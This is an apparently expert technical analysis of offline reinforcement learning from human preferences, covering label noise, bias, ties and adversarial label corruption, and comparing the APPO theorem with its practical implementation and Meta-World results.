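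Independence often fails in practice. In one experiment on reward-free representations, Yang and colleagues build 2,000 pairs from only 400 segments, so each segment appears in ten pairs on average. More labels on the same segments can't make up for behaviour missing from those segments. A judge's habits can also make their labels correlated. Suppose ten judges label 200 pairs each, and two labels from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05. The 2,000 labels are then worth only about 180 independent ones for estimating a single preference rate.

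### The price of near-certain preferences

For the logistic link function, the slope at a return difference $x$ is $\sigma(x)[1-\sigma(x)]$. It is smallest at the ends of the range, so if returns lie between 0 and $R$,

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$$

| Largest return difference | Preference at that difference | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
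| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

The $\kappa^2$ in APPO's label count comes from converting errors in predicted probabilities into errors in return differences, which can be up to $\kappa$ times as large. Increasing the return difference from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability of winning by 2.5 percentage points, but increasing it from 5 to 5.1 adds only 0.06 points. With $M$ labels, the bound on the error in returns is therefore proportional to $\kappa/\sqrt M$, so the number of labels needed to keep it below a fixed target is proportional to $\kappa^2$.

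Oddly, $\kappa$ can be smaller when judges are less decisive. Suppose the probability of a preference is $\sigma(x/\tau)$, where a larger temperature $\tau$ means less decisive judges. For returns up to 10, $\kappa$ is 22,000 at a temperature of 1 and about 51 at a temperature of 10. It is lowest, at about 45, when judges get even the most extreme comparison right only 82% of the time. This is partly justified, because a judge who always picks the better trajectory reveals the order but not the size of the gap. But the theorem also treats every label as if it came from the flattest part of the curve.

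For the logistic link, the square looks avoidable. When one trajectory nearly always wins, the observed share of wins is also less noisy, since its variance with $n$ labels is $p(1-p)/n$ for a true probability $p$. For this link, $p(1-p)$ is exactly the slope. The standard error of the estimated return difference is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{slope}/n}}{\text{slope}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \cdot \text{slope}}}$$

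and the number of labels grows like $\kappa$. To estimate a difference of 5 with a standard error of 0.5, one needs about 600 labels. A calculation that always uses the largest possible variance, 1/4, asks for 22,600.

The same improvement seems possible for general reward classes. Standard proofs for maximum likelihood bound the Hellinger distance between the predicted and true label distributions, which is more sensitive than the difference in probabilities when those probabilities are near 0 or 1. With a logistic link, converting that distance directly into return differences gives a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ instead of $\kappa$. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Kang and Oh include this step in their theorems.

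Zhan and colleagues improve on Zhu and colleagues' earlier result for linear rewards. The earlier label count contains a factor $e^{4b}$, where $b$ is the product of the bounds on the sizes of the features and their weights. The newer one contains $e^{2R}$, and $R$ is never more than $b$. If $b$ and $R$ are both 5, the factor drops from 485 million to 22,000.

Neither change removes the exponential dependence on the range of returns, but choosing pairs with similar returns can. Suppose returns go up to 10, but the returns of the two trajectories in each labelled pair differ by at most 1. The link function is steep at the true differences, so a reward function that gets a difference badly wrong also predicts the label badly. A direct calculation then gives a conversion factor of about 33 instead of 22,000. However, the theorem assumes that the user draws pairs at random.

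Comparing actions has a similar effect. The label count in Zhan and colleagues' theorem for action comparisons depends on how much one action can change the return if all later choices are optimal, which can be far less than the range of whole returns. In the 25-step example with one unit of reward for each step left, a single action changes the return by 1, so the relevant $\kappa$ is about 5, compared with 70 billion for whole trajectories.

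### Return or regret

When judges compare short clips, they may take into account what each clip leads to. Suppose a robot earns reward only when it reaches a door. One clip shows it walking towards the door and another shows it walking away, but it doesn't reach the door in either. Both clips have zero total reward, so the standard model predicts that each will be preferred half the time, whereas most people would presumably prefer the first.

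Regret is one way to describe such judgements. The regret of an action is how much it reduces the return that optimal behaviour could still achieve, and the regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its actions. CPL, a 2024 method by Hejna and colleagues, uses a regret-based model of preferences.

The effect of a wrong label depends on who makes the mistake. Suppose an episode has two steps, and judges compare one-step segments. Working at the first step gives a reward of −0.2 at that step and 1 at the second, while resting gives 0 at both.

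If the judges respond to the reward within a segment, they prefer resting to working at the first step 55% of the time. A learner that assumes they responded to regret concludes that resting is better and loses 0.8 in reward. If it instead assumes they responded to reward, it estimates the loss in reward from working at the first step and the gain at the second, adds them, and chooses to work.

If the judges respond to regret, they prefer working 69% of the time, because resting has a regret of 0.8. A learner that mistakes negative regret for reward still chooses to work. By the performance difference lemma, a policy's average total regret over an episode equals the gap between its value and the optimal value. Treating regret as a negative reward therefore ranks all policies correctly, provided that the learner estimates regret accurately.

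That proviso requires the reward class to contain the regret function, which can be as complicated as the optimal policy's value function even if the true reward is simple. It also requires episodes to have a fixed length, as in APPO's theorem. Labels on segments of equal length cannot be used to detect an extra 0.1 in the estimated reward of every step. If an agent can end an episode early, that extra reward gives it a reason to keep going instead.

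### Ties

The standard model has no label for a tie. One common treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, and another excludes the pair. The right choice depends on why judges declare ties.

Suppose that the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are in the ratio $e^{x/2} : 1 : e^{-x/2}$, where $x$ is the true return difference. A difference of 2 then gives 67% wins, 24% ties and 9% losses. The ratio of wins to losses is $e^x$, so leaving out the ties recovers the true difference. Counting each tie as half a win reduces the estimate from 2 to about 1.3.

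Suppose instead that judges declare a tie whenever the difference between two trajectories' returns is below some threshold. A tie then shows that the returns are close, and an algorithm that ignores it can give them very different estimates. Yang and colleagues mention Multi-Type Preference Learning, a 2025 method that uses ties to push the predicted rewards of the two trajectories together. It was designed for online learning, but the idea doesn't depend on collecting new data.

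### Judges with different aims

Suppose 70% of judges prefer B to A by 1 unit of reward, and the other 30% prefer A to B by 4 units. Averaged over all judges, A is better by 0.5. But the pooled labels favour B, which wins

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 51.7\%$$

of the comparisons. With unlimited labels, the reward estimate for B is 0.07 higher than for A.

The cause is the same flattening that makes $\kappa$ large. A judge who cares four times as much can't give four times as many labels, and strengthening a preference that is already nearly certain barely changes the share of wins. A majority vote would also choose B, so the estimate is wrong only if the user wants to maximise average reward.

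Labels pooled from several judges usually don't fit any single Bradley-Terry model, even if each judge follows one. The fitted reward is then a compromise that depends on which pairs are in the data, so two users with the same judges but different recordings can get different rewards. If the data show which judge gave each label, the user can fit separate rewards for different groups of judges and decide explicitly how to combine them. Sometimes the pooled majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can represent this cycle, which motivates using games between policies.

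### Random errors

Some labels are simply mistakes, for example because a judge pressed the wrong button. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of labels is reversed at random, whatever the pair. If the true return difference is $x$, the better trajectory then wins with probability

$$\rho + (1-2\rho)\,\sigma(x)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two options have a true reward difference of 2 and 20% of labels are randomly reversed, the better option is labeled as preferred 72.8% of the time instead of 88.1%. An algorithm that doesn't account for the reversals estimates a difference of $\ln(0.7285/0.2715)$, or about 0.99.

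| True difference | Share of wins with 20% reversals | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 79.6% | 1.36 |

The estimates preserve the order, but they shrink large differences more than small ones, and none in the table can exceed $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. This uneven shrinkage can change which policy is best, whereas shrinking every difference by the same factor would not.

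This can change the choice of policy, because a policy's value is an average over trajectories. Suppose a safe action always gives a return of 2, while a risky one gives 5 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, at 2.5. If judges compare each outcome only with a baseline return of 0, the estimated value is 0.99 for the safe action and 0.68 (half of 1.36) for the risky one. The algorithm then picks the safe action and loses 0.5 in average return, however many labels it has.

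If the user knows the error rate, the formula for the share of wins can serve as the link function, because it increases with $x$. APPO's theorem then applies, and the only change is that $\kappa$ is multiplied by $1/(1-2\rho)$. The required number of labels is multiplied by the square of that factor, which is 2.8 for an error rate of 20% and 25 for 40%, and grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%, where the labels contain no information.

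Random errors also remove the reduction in required labels described above for near-certain preferences. With clean logistic labels, estimating a difference of 5 to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 600 labels. If labels are reversed at a known rate, it takes about 1,500 at a rate of 1% and about 41,000 at 20%. The share of wins still changes little with the return difference, but it is now noisier. In this case, the $\kappa^2$ in the theorem reflects a real need for more labels.

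Another remedy changes the loss instead of the link function. Let $\ell(y)$ be the loss for label $y$. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(y) - \rho\,\ell(1-y)}{1-2\rho}$$

The average of this corrected loss over the random reversals equals the loss on the clean label. At an error rate of 20%, it multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss on the opposite label. The formula works for any loss on two-way labels, so it also gives a robust version of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The correction magnifies the influence of each label by $1/(1-2\rho)$, so training again needs about 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% error rate.

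A flexible network can keep lowering the corrected loss by making extreme predictions, because the subtracted term grows without limit as the predicted probability of a recorded label approaches 1. Bounding the reward prevents this. The version with a modified link function doesn't have this problem, because its loss can't fall below $-\ln(1-\rho)$.

Both remedies need the right error rate, and in this example overstating it is more dangerous than understating it. Suppose the true difference is 2 and the true rate is 20%. A user who assumes 10% gets an estimate of 1.30, which is closer to the truth than the uncorrected estimate. If the true rate is 10% and the user assumes 20%, the better trajectory wins more often than the model predicts for any finite difference, so the estimate goes to its upper bound.

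The rate of reversed labels can't be estimated from a single pair, because a share of 72.8% fits both a return difference of 2 with 20% of labels reversed and a difference of 0.99 with none reversed. It can be estimated from comparisons among three trajectories. If their true returns are 0, 2 and 4, labels with 20% reversals correspond to gaps of 0.99 between neighbours but only 1.32 between the lowest and the highest. The larger gap should equal the sum of the smaller ones, 1.98, so the mismatch is evidence of errors, or at least of a wrong link function.

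### Systematic bias

Labeling errors do more harm when they depend on what the trajectories contain. In the three-action example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and B should beat A 57.4% of the time. Suppose judges are used to seeing A and record some of B's wins as wins for A, but never the reverse. If they misrecord 13% of B's wins, the two actions look equally good. If they misrecord 20%, B wins only 46% of the comparisons, and its estimated reward is 0.16 below A's even with unlimited labels.

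Random errors at the same rate would have left B in front, because they pull every share of wins towards 50%, while biased errors can push a share past 50%.

Bias can also be impossible to detect from the labels alone. Suppose judges respond to the true return plus a bonus for smooth-looking movement. Their labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the bonus as part of the reward, and have the same distribution as labels from accurate judges who value smoothness for its own sake. No test on these labels can distinguish the two cases, and the wrong reward will also fit held-out labels from the same judges. To detect the bias, the user needs outside evidence, such as measured outcomes or labels from judges who don't share it.

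### Why the reward player does not correct a biased estimate

APPO's pessimism does not necessarily protect against such mistakes. The reward player chooses the least favourable reward, subject to a penalty on distance from the reward estimate. If the estimate is biased, this penalty also applies to moving towards the true reward.

In the example with 20% of B's wins misrecorded, the policy player always picks A for any penalty weight above about 0.6, and the reward player has no incentive to correct the gap between A and B. The policy earns 0.5, compared with 0.53 for the recorded behaviour and 0.8 for B. More labels reduce the algorithm's uncertainty without correcting its estimate.

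The loss bound contains the term $(\sqrt{C_{TR}} + \lambda)\,\epsilon_r$, where $\epsilon_r$ bounds the error of the reward estimate on recorded pairs. This error shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$ when the labels are correct, but approaches a positive limit when they are biased. The bound multiplies that limit by more than $C_{TR}$, since $\lambda$ must be larger than $C_{TR}$. In the example, the root-mean-square error on recorded pairs is about 0.2 and the average error is about 0.08. Using each where it appears in the proof, with $C_{TR}=10$ and $\lambda=11$, gives a bound of about 1.5, which guarantees nothing in this case because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

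FREEHAND's confidence set has a similar weakness. The evidence against the true reward grows linearly with the number of biased labels, while the slack in the theorem grows at most logarithmically for standard reward classes. In the example, each random pair adds about 0.0048 on average to the log-likelihood gap. The set therefore excludes the true reward after about 520 pairs if the slack is 2.5, and after about 2,100 if it is 10. Until then the set may still protect the policy, so more biased labels can make the result worse.

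A user who suspects bias could let the slack grow with the data. With a slack of about 0.0048 per pair, the set would keep the true reward however many pairs there were. But it would also contain rewards under which A is better than B, and others under which C is best. The only policy guaranteed to do no worse than the recorded behaviour would then be that behaviour itself, which has a reward of 0.53, so the user would avoid a loss but would not find B.

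### Adversarial corruption

In the adversarial corruption model, an adversary sees all the records before choosing which to alter. The model also covers accidental errors of unknown form, because it limits only how many records are wrong. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labelled pairs is corrupt. The adversary can reverse the labels or alter the features of the trajectories.

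A small fraction of wrong labels can be enough, because only some pairs matter. In the three-action example, about 18% of random pairs compare A with B. To make B look no better than A, an adversary has to change 7.4% of those labels from favouring B to favouring A, which is 1.3% of all pairs. Changing the same share in the other direction could hide a problem in which B is worse than A by 0.3. A and B would then each win half their comparisons in both problems, and no algorithm could tell which problem it faced. If it chooses between A and B, its expected losses in the two problems add up to 0.3, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more, however much data it has.

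Rare actions are easier targets. To make C look as good as B, the adversary only needs to alter about 3 in 10,000 pairs, since so few of them include C. As a rough rule, a small corrupt fraction $\varepsilon$ can shift the estimated gap between two actions by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{share of pairs that compare them} \times \text{slope of the link function}}$$

Poor coverage and a large $\kappa$ therefore make corruption more harmful, just as they increase the number of labels needed.

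Pessimism helps against the attack on C. With a penalty weight of 11, APPO gives C at most 2.3% of the probability, whatever C's estimated reward. Pessimism doesn't help against the attack on B, because A and B are common enough in the recordings that the game stays close to their estimated rewards. The user has to deal with corrupted labels for well-covered behaviour when fitting the reward.

The methods in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* do this in stages. They first learn a reward model with confidence sets that allow for corruption, then look for a policy that is pessimistically optimal over those sets. The search uses an existing algorithm for corrupt data with observed rewards as an oracle, meaning a subroutine with a guaranteed accuracy. Depending on how well the data cover the relevant policies, the oracle is either zero-order, which returns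 only values, or first-order, which also returns how the values change with the reward. The paper claims the first known provable guarantees for offline preference-based learning from corrupt data. Its methods still require coverage, and the floor above applies to them as to any other algorithm.

A robust reward estimate could also replace the ordinary one in APPO. Kang and Oh note that the practical version works with any method of learning the reward. The proof uses the labels only through a bound on the estimate's error on recorded pairs. If a robust method reduces that error, the guarantee improves accordingly, though any remaining error is still multiplied by more than $C_{TR}$. Altered trajectories would need separate treatment, because APPO also uses the recorded trajectories for its transition model and penalty.

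Other methods try to identify and discard wrong labels. Yang and colleagues cite RIME, a 2024 method for online learning that filters out suspected errors during training. Filtering is hard when correct labels are random. If B is better than A by 0.3, a perfectly careful judge following the Bradley-Terry model still prefers A 43% of the time. A filter that removes labels because they disagree with the current estimate would overstate the gap between A and B. If the labels are systematically biased, it could even remove the accurate ones.

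### Experiments with random noise

Yang and colleagues tested how random label errors affect FB-PbRL, their method based on reward-free representations. They used simulated four-legged and two-legged robots, with four tasks for each and 2,000 labelled pairs per task. A program generated the labels from the true rewards and declared a tie when two returns were close. The researchers then corrupted a fraction of the labels and repeated the training with five random seeds.

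With clean labels, FB-PbRL had an average return of 847 on the four-legged tasks, compared with 631 for the best earlier offline method tested. As label noise increased to 20%, FB-PbRL got gradually worse but still outperformed all the earlier methods. On the two-legged tasks, its performance clearly dropped only at 20% noise. In a further test on the four-legged robot, all the methods that learned from preferences got worse as the noise approached 50%, and FB-PbRL lost much of its lead.

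The noise was milder than these percentages suggest. In the main description of the experiment, labels flip with the stated probability, but in the detailed protocol, a corrupted preference becomes either its opposite or a tie. If both are equally likely, 20% noise reverses only 10% of the preferences and makes another 10% ties. The basic preference loss ignores ties, so about 11% of the remaining preferences are wrong, not counting any original ties that the noise turned into preferences. At 50% noise, the figure is about a third.

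By the calculation above, the algorithm should need about 1.7 times as many labels at an error rate of 11%. That increase matters little for this method, since reducing the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 in a separate test with less data lowered its performance by only about 10%. The results are therefore consistent with random errors, and don't show how the method would cope with bias.

FB-PbRL's loss may also limit the effect of wrong labels. The method represents a task and each segment as vectors, and scores a segment by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the task's. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so the model never predicts a preference with more than 88% confidence, and a wrong label can add at most about 2.1 to the loss. With an ordinary logistic loss and returns up to 10, one wrong label can add about 10. Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation separately.

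### Experiments with human labels

The same study includes three data sets labelled by human judges. In two of them, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen to a target position. The recordings come from human demonstrations (pen-human) or from a policy trained to imitate them (pen-cloned), and each data set has 100 labelled pairs of 100-step segments. In the third, a robot arm has to press a button, and there are 200 labelled pairs of 25-step segments. Yang and colleagues compare their method with the earlier methods DPPO, which learns a policy directly from preferences, and LiRE, which learns rewards from ranked lists. They report returns for the pen tasks and success rates for the button task.

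| Data set | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-human | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
| Pen-cloned | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |
| Button press | 50.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

The human judges' labels for the pen tasks contradicted the benchmark's reward function in 60% of pairs on pen-human and 55% on pen-cloned, compared with the 50% expected from random labels. With 100 pairs, random labels would produce at least 60 contradictions about 3% of the time and at least 55 about 18% of the time. The labels may therefore contain almost no information about the benchmark's reward, or slightly favor the option with lower reward.

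Yang and colleagues interpret the contradictions as noise and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance on these tasks. But DPPO and FB-PbRL both score at least 70, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If random errors had reversed 60% of the labels, a reward model fitted accurately to them would rank trajectories in the opposite order to the true reward, and a policy that followed it should do badly.

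The policies may have succeeded mostly because of the recordings. Human demonstrations and their imitations already contain good pen-turning, and offline algorithms that stay close to such data can do well even with a wrong reward. Yang and colleagues chose other benchmarks for their main experiments to avoid this problem. Another possible explanation is that the judges consistently valued something that the reward function measures poorly, such as visible progress within a segment. A rate of contradiction can't distinguish between these explanations. Distinguishing them would require repeated labels on the same pairs, to measure how consistent the judges are, and a run with randomly assigned labels, to measure how much the labels contribute.

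## The algorithm that is proved and the algorithm that is run

The version of APPO run in the experiments differs at nearly every step from the algorithm in its theorem. Kang and Oh present the two separately, one for the proof and a "practical version" that trains neural networks.

| | Algorithm in the theorem | Program in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward player's move | Exact minimum over all value functions in the class | One gradient step on a random batch of data |
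| Policy update | Old probabilities times $e^{\eta f}$ | One gradient step on a neural network, with a bonus for randomness |
| Output | Mixture of all $T$ policies | The trained network |
| Unit of data | Whole episodes | 25-step segments |
| Next state | Average over a learned transition model | The one state in the recording |
| Actions | A finite number | Continuous motor commands |
| Later rewards | Full weight up to step $H$ | Discount factor of 0.99 |
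| Source of the recordings | One fixed policy | Agents that were still learning |

The program also trains two value networks and uses the lower of their predictions as its estimate of a state's value. This is a common way to reduce overestimation, but it adds some pessimism that the theorem doesn't include.

The experiments use continuous actions, which is enough to put them outside the theorem. The bound contains the logarithm of the number of actions, which is infinite in a continuous action space. The trajectory coverage constant is also infinite if the optimal policy is deterministic and the behaviour policy draws its actions from a continuous distribution.

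### Gradient steps instead of an exact minimum

Each round, the program takes one gradient step for the reward player, using 256 recorded transitions and 16 pairs of segments, then one step for the policy. It runs 250,000 rounds.

The proof can tolerate some inaccuracy here, although Kang and Oh don't work this out. Let $J_t(f)$ be the reward player's objective in round $t$, and let $Q^t$ be the current policy's value function under the true reward. The proof uses the exact minimisation only to conclude that $J_t(f^t) \le J_t(Q^t)$. Suppose the program achieves only

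$$J_t(f^t) \;\le\; J_t(Q^t) + \xi_t$$

The bound on the loss then grows by the average of $\xi_t$ over the rounds. The reward player therefore only needs a value function that scores about as well as the true value function, not the best one in the class.

Nobody can measure $\xi_t$, because $Q^t$ is unknown. A training curve that has levelled off doesn't show that $\xi_t$ is small, since the network may have stopped at a poor local minimum. The objective also multiplies the deviation penalty by $\lambda$, so small errors in fitting it can have a large effect. With $\lambda = 33$, an average excess of 0.01 in the penalty adds 0.33 to the bound.

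### What "computationally efficient" covers

Kang and Oh call APPO computationally efficient because it replaces FREEHAND's search over confidence sets with two standard problems per round, but this does not prove that APPO runs in polynomial time. The theorem bounds the number of rounds and treats each minimisation as a single operation, however long it takes. For neural networks, minimisation can take prohibitively long because finding the best weights is NP-hard in the worst case, even for very small networks.

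The reward player's problem can be solved in polynomial time when the value function is a table of numbers or a weighted sum of known features. The implied reward is then linear in those numbers or weights, so the objective is a linear term plus an average of absolute values of linear terms. Minimising it is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. With a neural network, the objective is still convex in the value function, but not in the network's weights.

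FREEHAND is also tractable in some of these cases. When the dynamics are known, the link function is logistic, and rewards are tabular and add up over steps, its confidence set is convex and its search is a convex problem. APPO's clearest computational gain in such settings comes when the dynamics are unknown, because it uses one fitted transition model instead of searching a set of them.

Neither APPO nor FREEHAND has a running-time guarantee with neural networks, and the practical versions of both alternate gradient steps. But APPO's theorem covers the penalised problem that its program is designed to solve, while FREEHAND's covers only the constrained problem.

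The exact algorithm would also need a lot of memory. Its policy in any round depends on the sum of all earlier value functions, and a sum of neural networks doesn't generally reduce to one network of the same size. In the earlier case with ten steps and about 7,000 rounds, it would have to store roughly 70,000 networks, one for each step and round. The program stores a single policy network, so it can't reproduce the exact update.

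### The last policy and the average policy

The theorem bounds the average loss of all the policies that APPO produces, so APPO returns a mixture of them. The last policy can be much worse than the average. For example, if 1,000 policies lose 0.01 on average and the largest possible loss is 1, ten of them, including the last, could lose 1 each.

This is a realistic concern in two-player games. Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ large, and the other chooses $y$ to make it small. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the distance from $(x, y)$ to the solution grows by 0.5% per step and is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. If they take turns, they keep circling the solution without approaching it, although the average of their positions approaches it. APPO's objective has the same product form, since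 it multiplies the probability of each action by that action's reward.

The penalty can dampen such cycles, and so can training the reward player faster than the policy player. The APPO program sets the value networks' learning rate to ten times the policy's, and Kang and Oh found that slowing down the policy made training more stable. Cheng and colleagues also train the two players at different speeds in the practical version of ATAC, but their guarantee covers a theoretical version and assumes that the policy player's average shortfall vanishes over the rounds.

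The APPO program's policy update also has a shorter memory than the one in the theorem. After $t$ rounds of the exact update, the probability of an action is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} f^i(s,a)\Big)$$

so every earlier value function still counts. The program trains its policy to score well under the current value networks, with a bonus for randomness. Only the slow learning rate preserves some influence from earlier rounds, and the regret bound doesn't cover this version.

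Kang and Oh cite Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), who also treat preference-based learning as a two-player game and prove that the optimisation converges. But that result is for online learning, and Kang and Oh point out that convergence doesn't necessarily bound the amount of data needed. Their own theorem bounds it without requiring the players to converge, provided that the reward player's moves are accurate. They prove neither convergence nor a data bound for the program they run.

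In the experiments, the reported score is the average of the last five evaluations, which are 5,000 steps apart. This equals the expected score of a mixture of five late policies, so it smooths out some of the fluctuation. A user who deploys only the final network doesn't get this smoothing.

### Segments instead of episodes

Using 25-step segments makes the coverage requirement less extreme. If the behaviour policy takes the optimal action half the time, the product of action ratios is about 34 million over a segment, compared with $2^{500}$ over a 500-step episode. The recordings must also cover the states in which the optimal policy's segments would begin.

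However, errors can add up across segments. An episode of 500 steps contains 20 segments, so an error of 0.1 in each segment's return could become an error of 2 over the whole episode. A theorem for the program would have to balance these effects, but Kang and Oh's theorem covers only whole episodes.

### One next state instead of an average

To calculate the reward implied by a value function, the theorem's algorithm averages over next states with its transition model. The program has no such model and uses the value of the next state in the recording.

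When transitions are random, this shortcut can change the answer even with unlimited data. Kang and Oh don't analyse the problem, so the following derivation is not theirs.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Its correct value is the mean, 3. If $q$ is the estimated value and $V'$ the value of the recorded next state, the average absolute error is

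$$\mathbb E|q - V'| = 0.3\,(10-q) + 0.7\,q = 3 + 0.4q \qquad \text{for } 0 \le q \le 10$$

This error is lowest at the median, $q = 0$, where it equals 3. At the correct value, $q = 3$, it is 4.2. More recordings would only make the algorithm choose the wrong answer more reliably. The theorem averages over next states first, which gives an error of $|q-3|$, and this is lowest at the correct value.

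APPO's penalty compares two segments, so the error matters only if it doesn't cancel in the subtraction. Suppose each segment has one step, and one takes the risky action while the other takes a safe action that always leads to a state worth 2. Let $d$ be the risky action's estimated value minus the safe action's. The recorded difference is 8 with probability 0.3 and −2 with probability 0.7, so the penalty is smallest at $d = -2$. The correct difference is 1. A policy that follows these estimates picks the safe action and loses 1 in value. Comparing two risky segments doesn't correct the error, because the risky action's estimated value cancels out.

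The error can also make a risky action look safe. If an action has a 5% chance of leading to a state worth −100 and otherwise leads to a state worth 0, its mean value is −5 but its median is 0. The penalty then favours a value of 0, which ignores the possible loss, even though the algorithm is meant to be cautious. The reward player's other term may lower the value, but only when the policy chooses the action more often than it appears in the recordings, and the size of the reduction doesn't reflect the risk.

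The size of the error depends on how the noise is distributed. If both segments in a pair have independent noise with the same distribution, their difference is symmetric, so its median equals its mean and the error disappears. Long segments also reduce the error when the random events are common. With a 30% chance of gaining 10 at each of 25 steps, the total has a mean of 75 and a median of 70, an error of only 0.2 per step. Rare events remain a problem. With a 1% chance of losing 10 at each of 25 steps, 78% of segments have no loss, so the median is 0 and the mean is −2.5.

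OPAC, the algorithm in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, avoids this error because it uses squared differences, which are smallest at the mean, and applies the noise correction described earlier. For the action with a 30% chance of 10, the correction subtracts the variance, 21, so the corrected error is $30 - 21 = 9$ for a prediction of 0 and $21 - 21 = 0$ for a prediction of 3, the mean.

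The same subtraction wouldn't fix an absolute loss. The smallest absolute error is 3, when the prediction is the median, 0. Subtracting 3 would therefore leave an error of 0 at the median and 1.2 at the mean.

OPAC's correction requires extra computation because the algorithm has to find the best prediction for every value function, reward and policy it considers. With neural networks, this adds another optimisation problem inside the reward player's. Cheng and colleagues include the same correction in the theoretical version of ATAC but use a surrogate loss in the practical one. OPAC's main results are theorems, with no experiments to show how well a neural version handles the extra problem.

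APPO's published tests are unlikely to reveal the problem with sampled next states, because they use a physics simulator in which the same full state and action lead to essentially the same next state. The average and the sample are therefore nearly equal.

### The Meta-World tests

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They used data sets that Choi and colleagues published in 2024. Each data set has between 100,000 and 800,000 entries, recorded during the training of agents that reached a success rate of about 50%.

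A program, rather than a human, used the true reward to label 500 or 1,000 random pairs of 25-step segments from the recordings. It preferred the segment with the higher return if the difference was more than 12.5 and otherwise declared a tie. These labels are more reliable than those in the theorem, where even a careful judge sometimes prefers the worse trajectory. They also break the theorem's assumption of a smooth link function, since the probability of a preference jumps from a tie to certainty once the difference exceeds 12.5.

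The most useful comparison is with a baseline called MR, for "Markovian reward". MR uses the same reward model as APPO but has no reward player. It passes the estimated rewards to implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm that is conservative in its own way. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The true-rewards column shows IQL's results when it is trained on the actual rewards.

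| Task | IQL, true rewards | MR, 500 labels | APPO, 500 labels | MR, 1,000 labels | APPO, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 10.1 | 53.5 | 8.5 | 59.0 |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 0.3 | 64.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 |
| Dial-turn | 75.4 | 61.4 | 81.0 | 69.4 | 81.4 |
| Box-close | 93.4 | 29.1 | 18.2 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 87.0 | 26.8 | 87.5 | 17.4 |
| Sweep-into | 78.8 | 28.4 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 18.2 |
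| Drawer-open | 100.0 | 98.0 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Lever-pull | 98.5 | 79.3 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 77.0 |
| Average | 86.1 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 56.1 |

Kang and Oh rank five methods on each of the 16 combinations of task and label count. APPO has the best average rank, 2.125. MR is second with a reported average of 2.316, though the average calculated from the published scores is 2.3125. The other three methods average between about 3.1 and 4.4.

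The two leading methods, APPO and MR, each beat the other in eight of the 16 cases. APPO's higher average success rate comes entirely from the two button tasks. On the other six tasks, MR averages 65% and APPO 53%. One of APPO's wins, on drawer-open with 1,000 labels, is by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the variation between runs.

The large differences are more informative. On button-press-topdown-wall, the same reward model leads to 0.3% success with IQL and 64.3% with APPO. IQL reaches 56.3% with true rewards, so errors in the reward estimate seem to make IQL fail but not APPO. A reward player is meant to provide this robustness. On sweep, IQL does almost as well with the estimated rewards as with the true ones, while APPO succeeds only 26.8% of the time. The reward estimate is evidently good enough for that task, so the problem must lie in how APPO uses it.

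Comparing APPO with MR doesn't isolate the effect of the reward player, because the two programs also learn values and policies differently. Better handling of reward errors can't explain why APPO beats IQL trained on the true rewards on dial-turn and button-press-topdown-wall. A cleaner test would switch off the reward player and leave the rest of APPO unchanged.

### What a setting of 0.03 means

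Kang and Oh use $\lambda = 0.03$ in all these tests, which looks far below the theorem's requirement that $\lambda$ exceed the trajectory coverage constant. But the program puts the factor on the other term. It minimises

$$0.03 \times (\text{estimated lead over the recordings}) + (\text{deviation penalty})$$

Dividing the objective by 0.03 doesn't change the minimiser and puts it in the theorem's form, with a penalty weight of about 33. A larger setting in the program therefore means a *smaller* penalty weight and more freedom for the reward player.

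The theorem and the program also differ in scale, because the theorem sums the lead over all the steps while the program averages it over recorded transitions. For a 25-step problem, matching the theorem's sum would raise the weight from 33 to about 830. Even that weight would satisfy the theorem's condition only if the set of actions were finite and the behaviour policy took a deterministic optimal policy's action with a probability of at least about 0.76 at every step.

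Kang and Oh's conference slides compare settings of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on three tasks with 1,000 labels. The last three correspond to weights of about 100, 33 and 10 in the theorem. A setting of 0 corresponds to an infinite weight, so the reward player never departs from the estimate. This is close to the cleaner test, except that using two value networks still adds pessimism. Kang and Oh conclude that APPO learns successfully over a wide range of settings, but that tuning improves its performance and stability. The tuning relies on success rates in the simulator, which an offline user wouldn't have.

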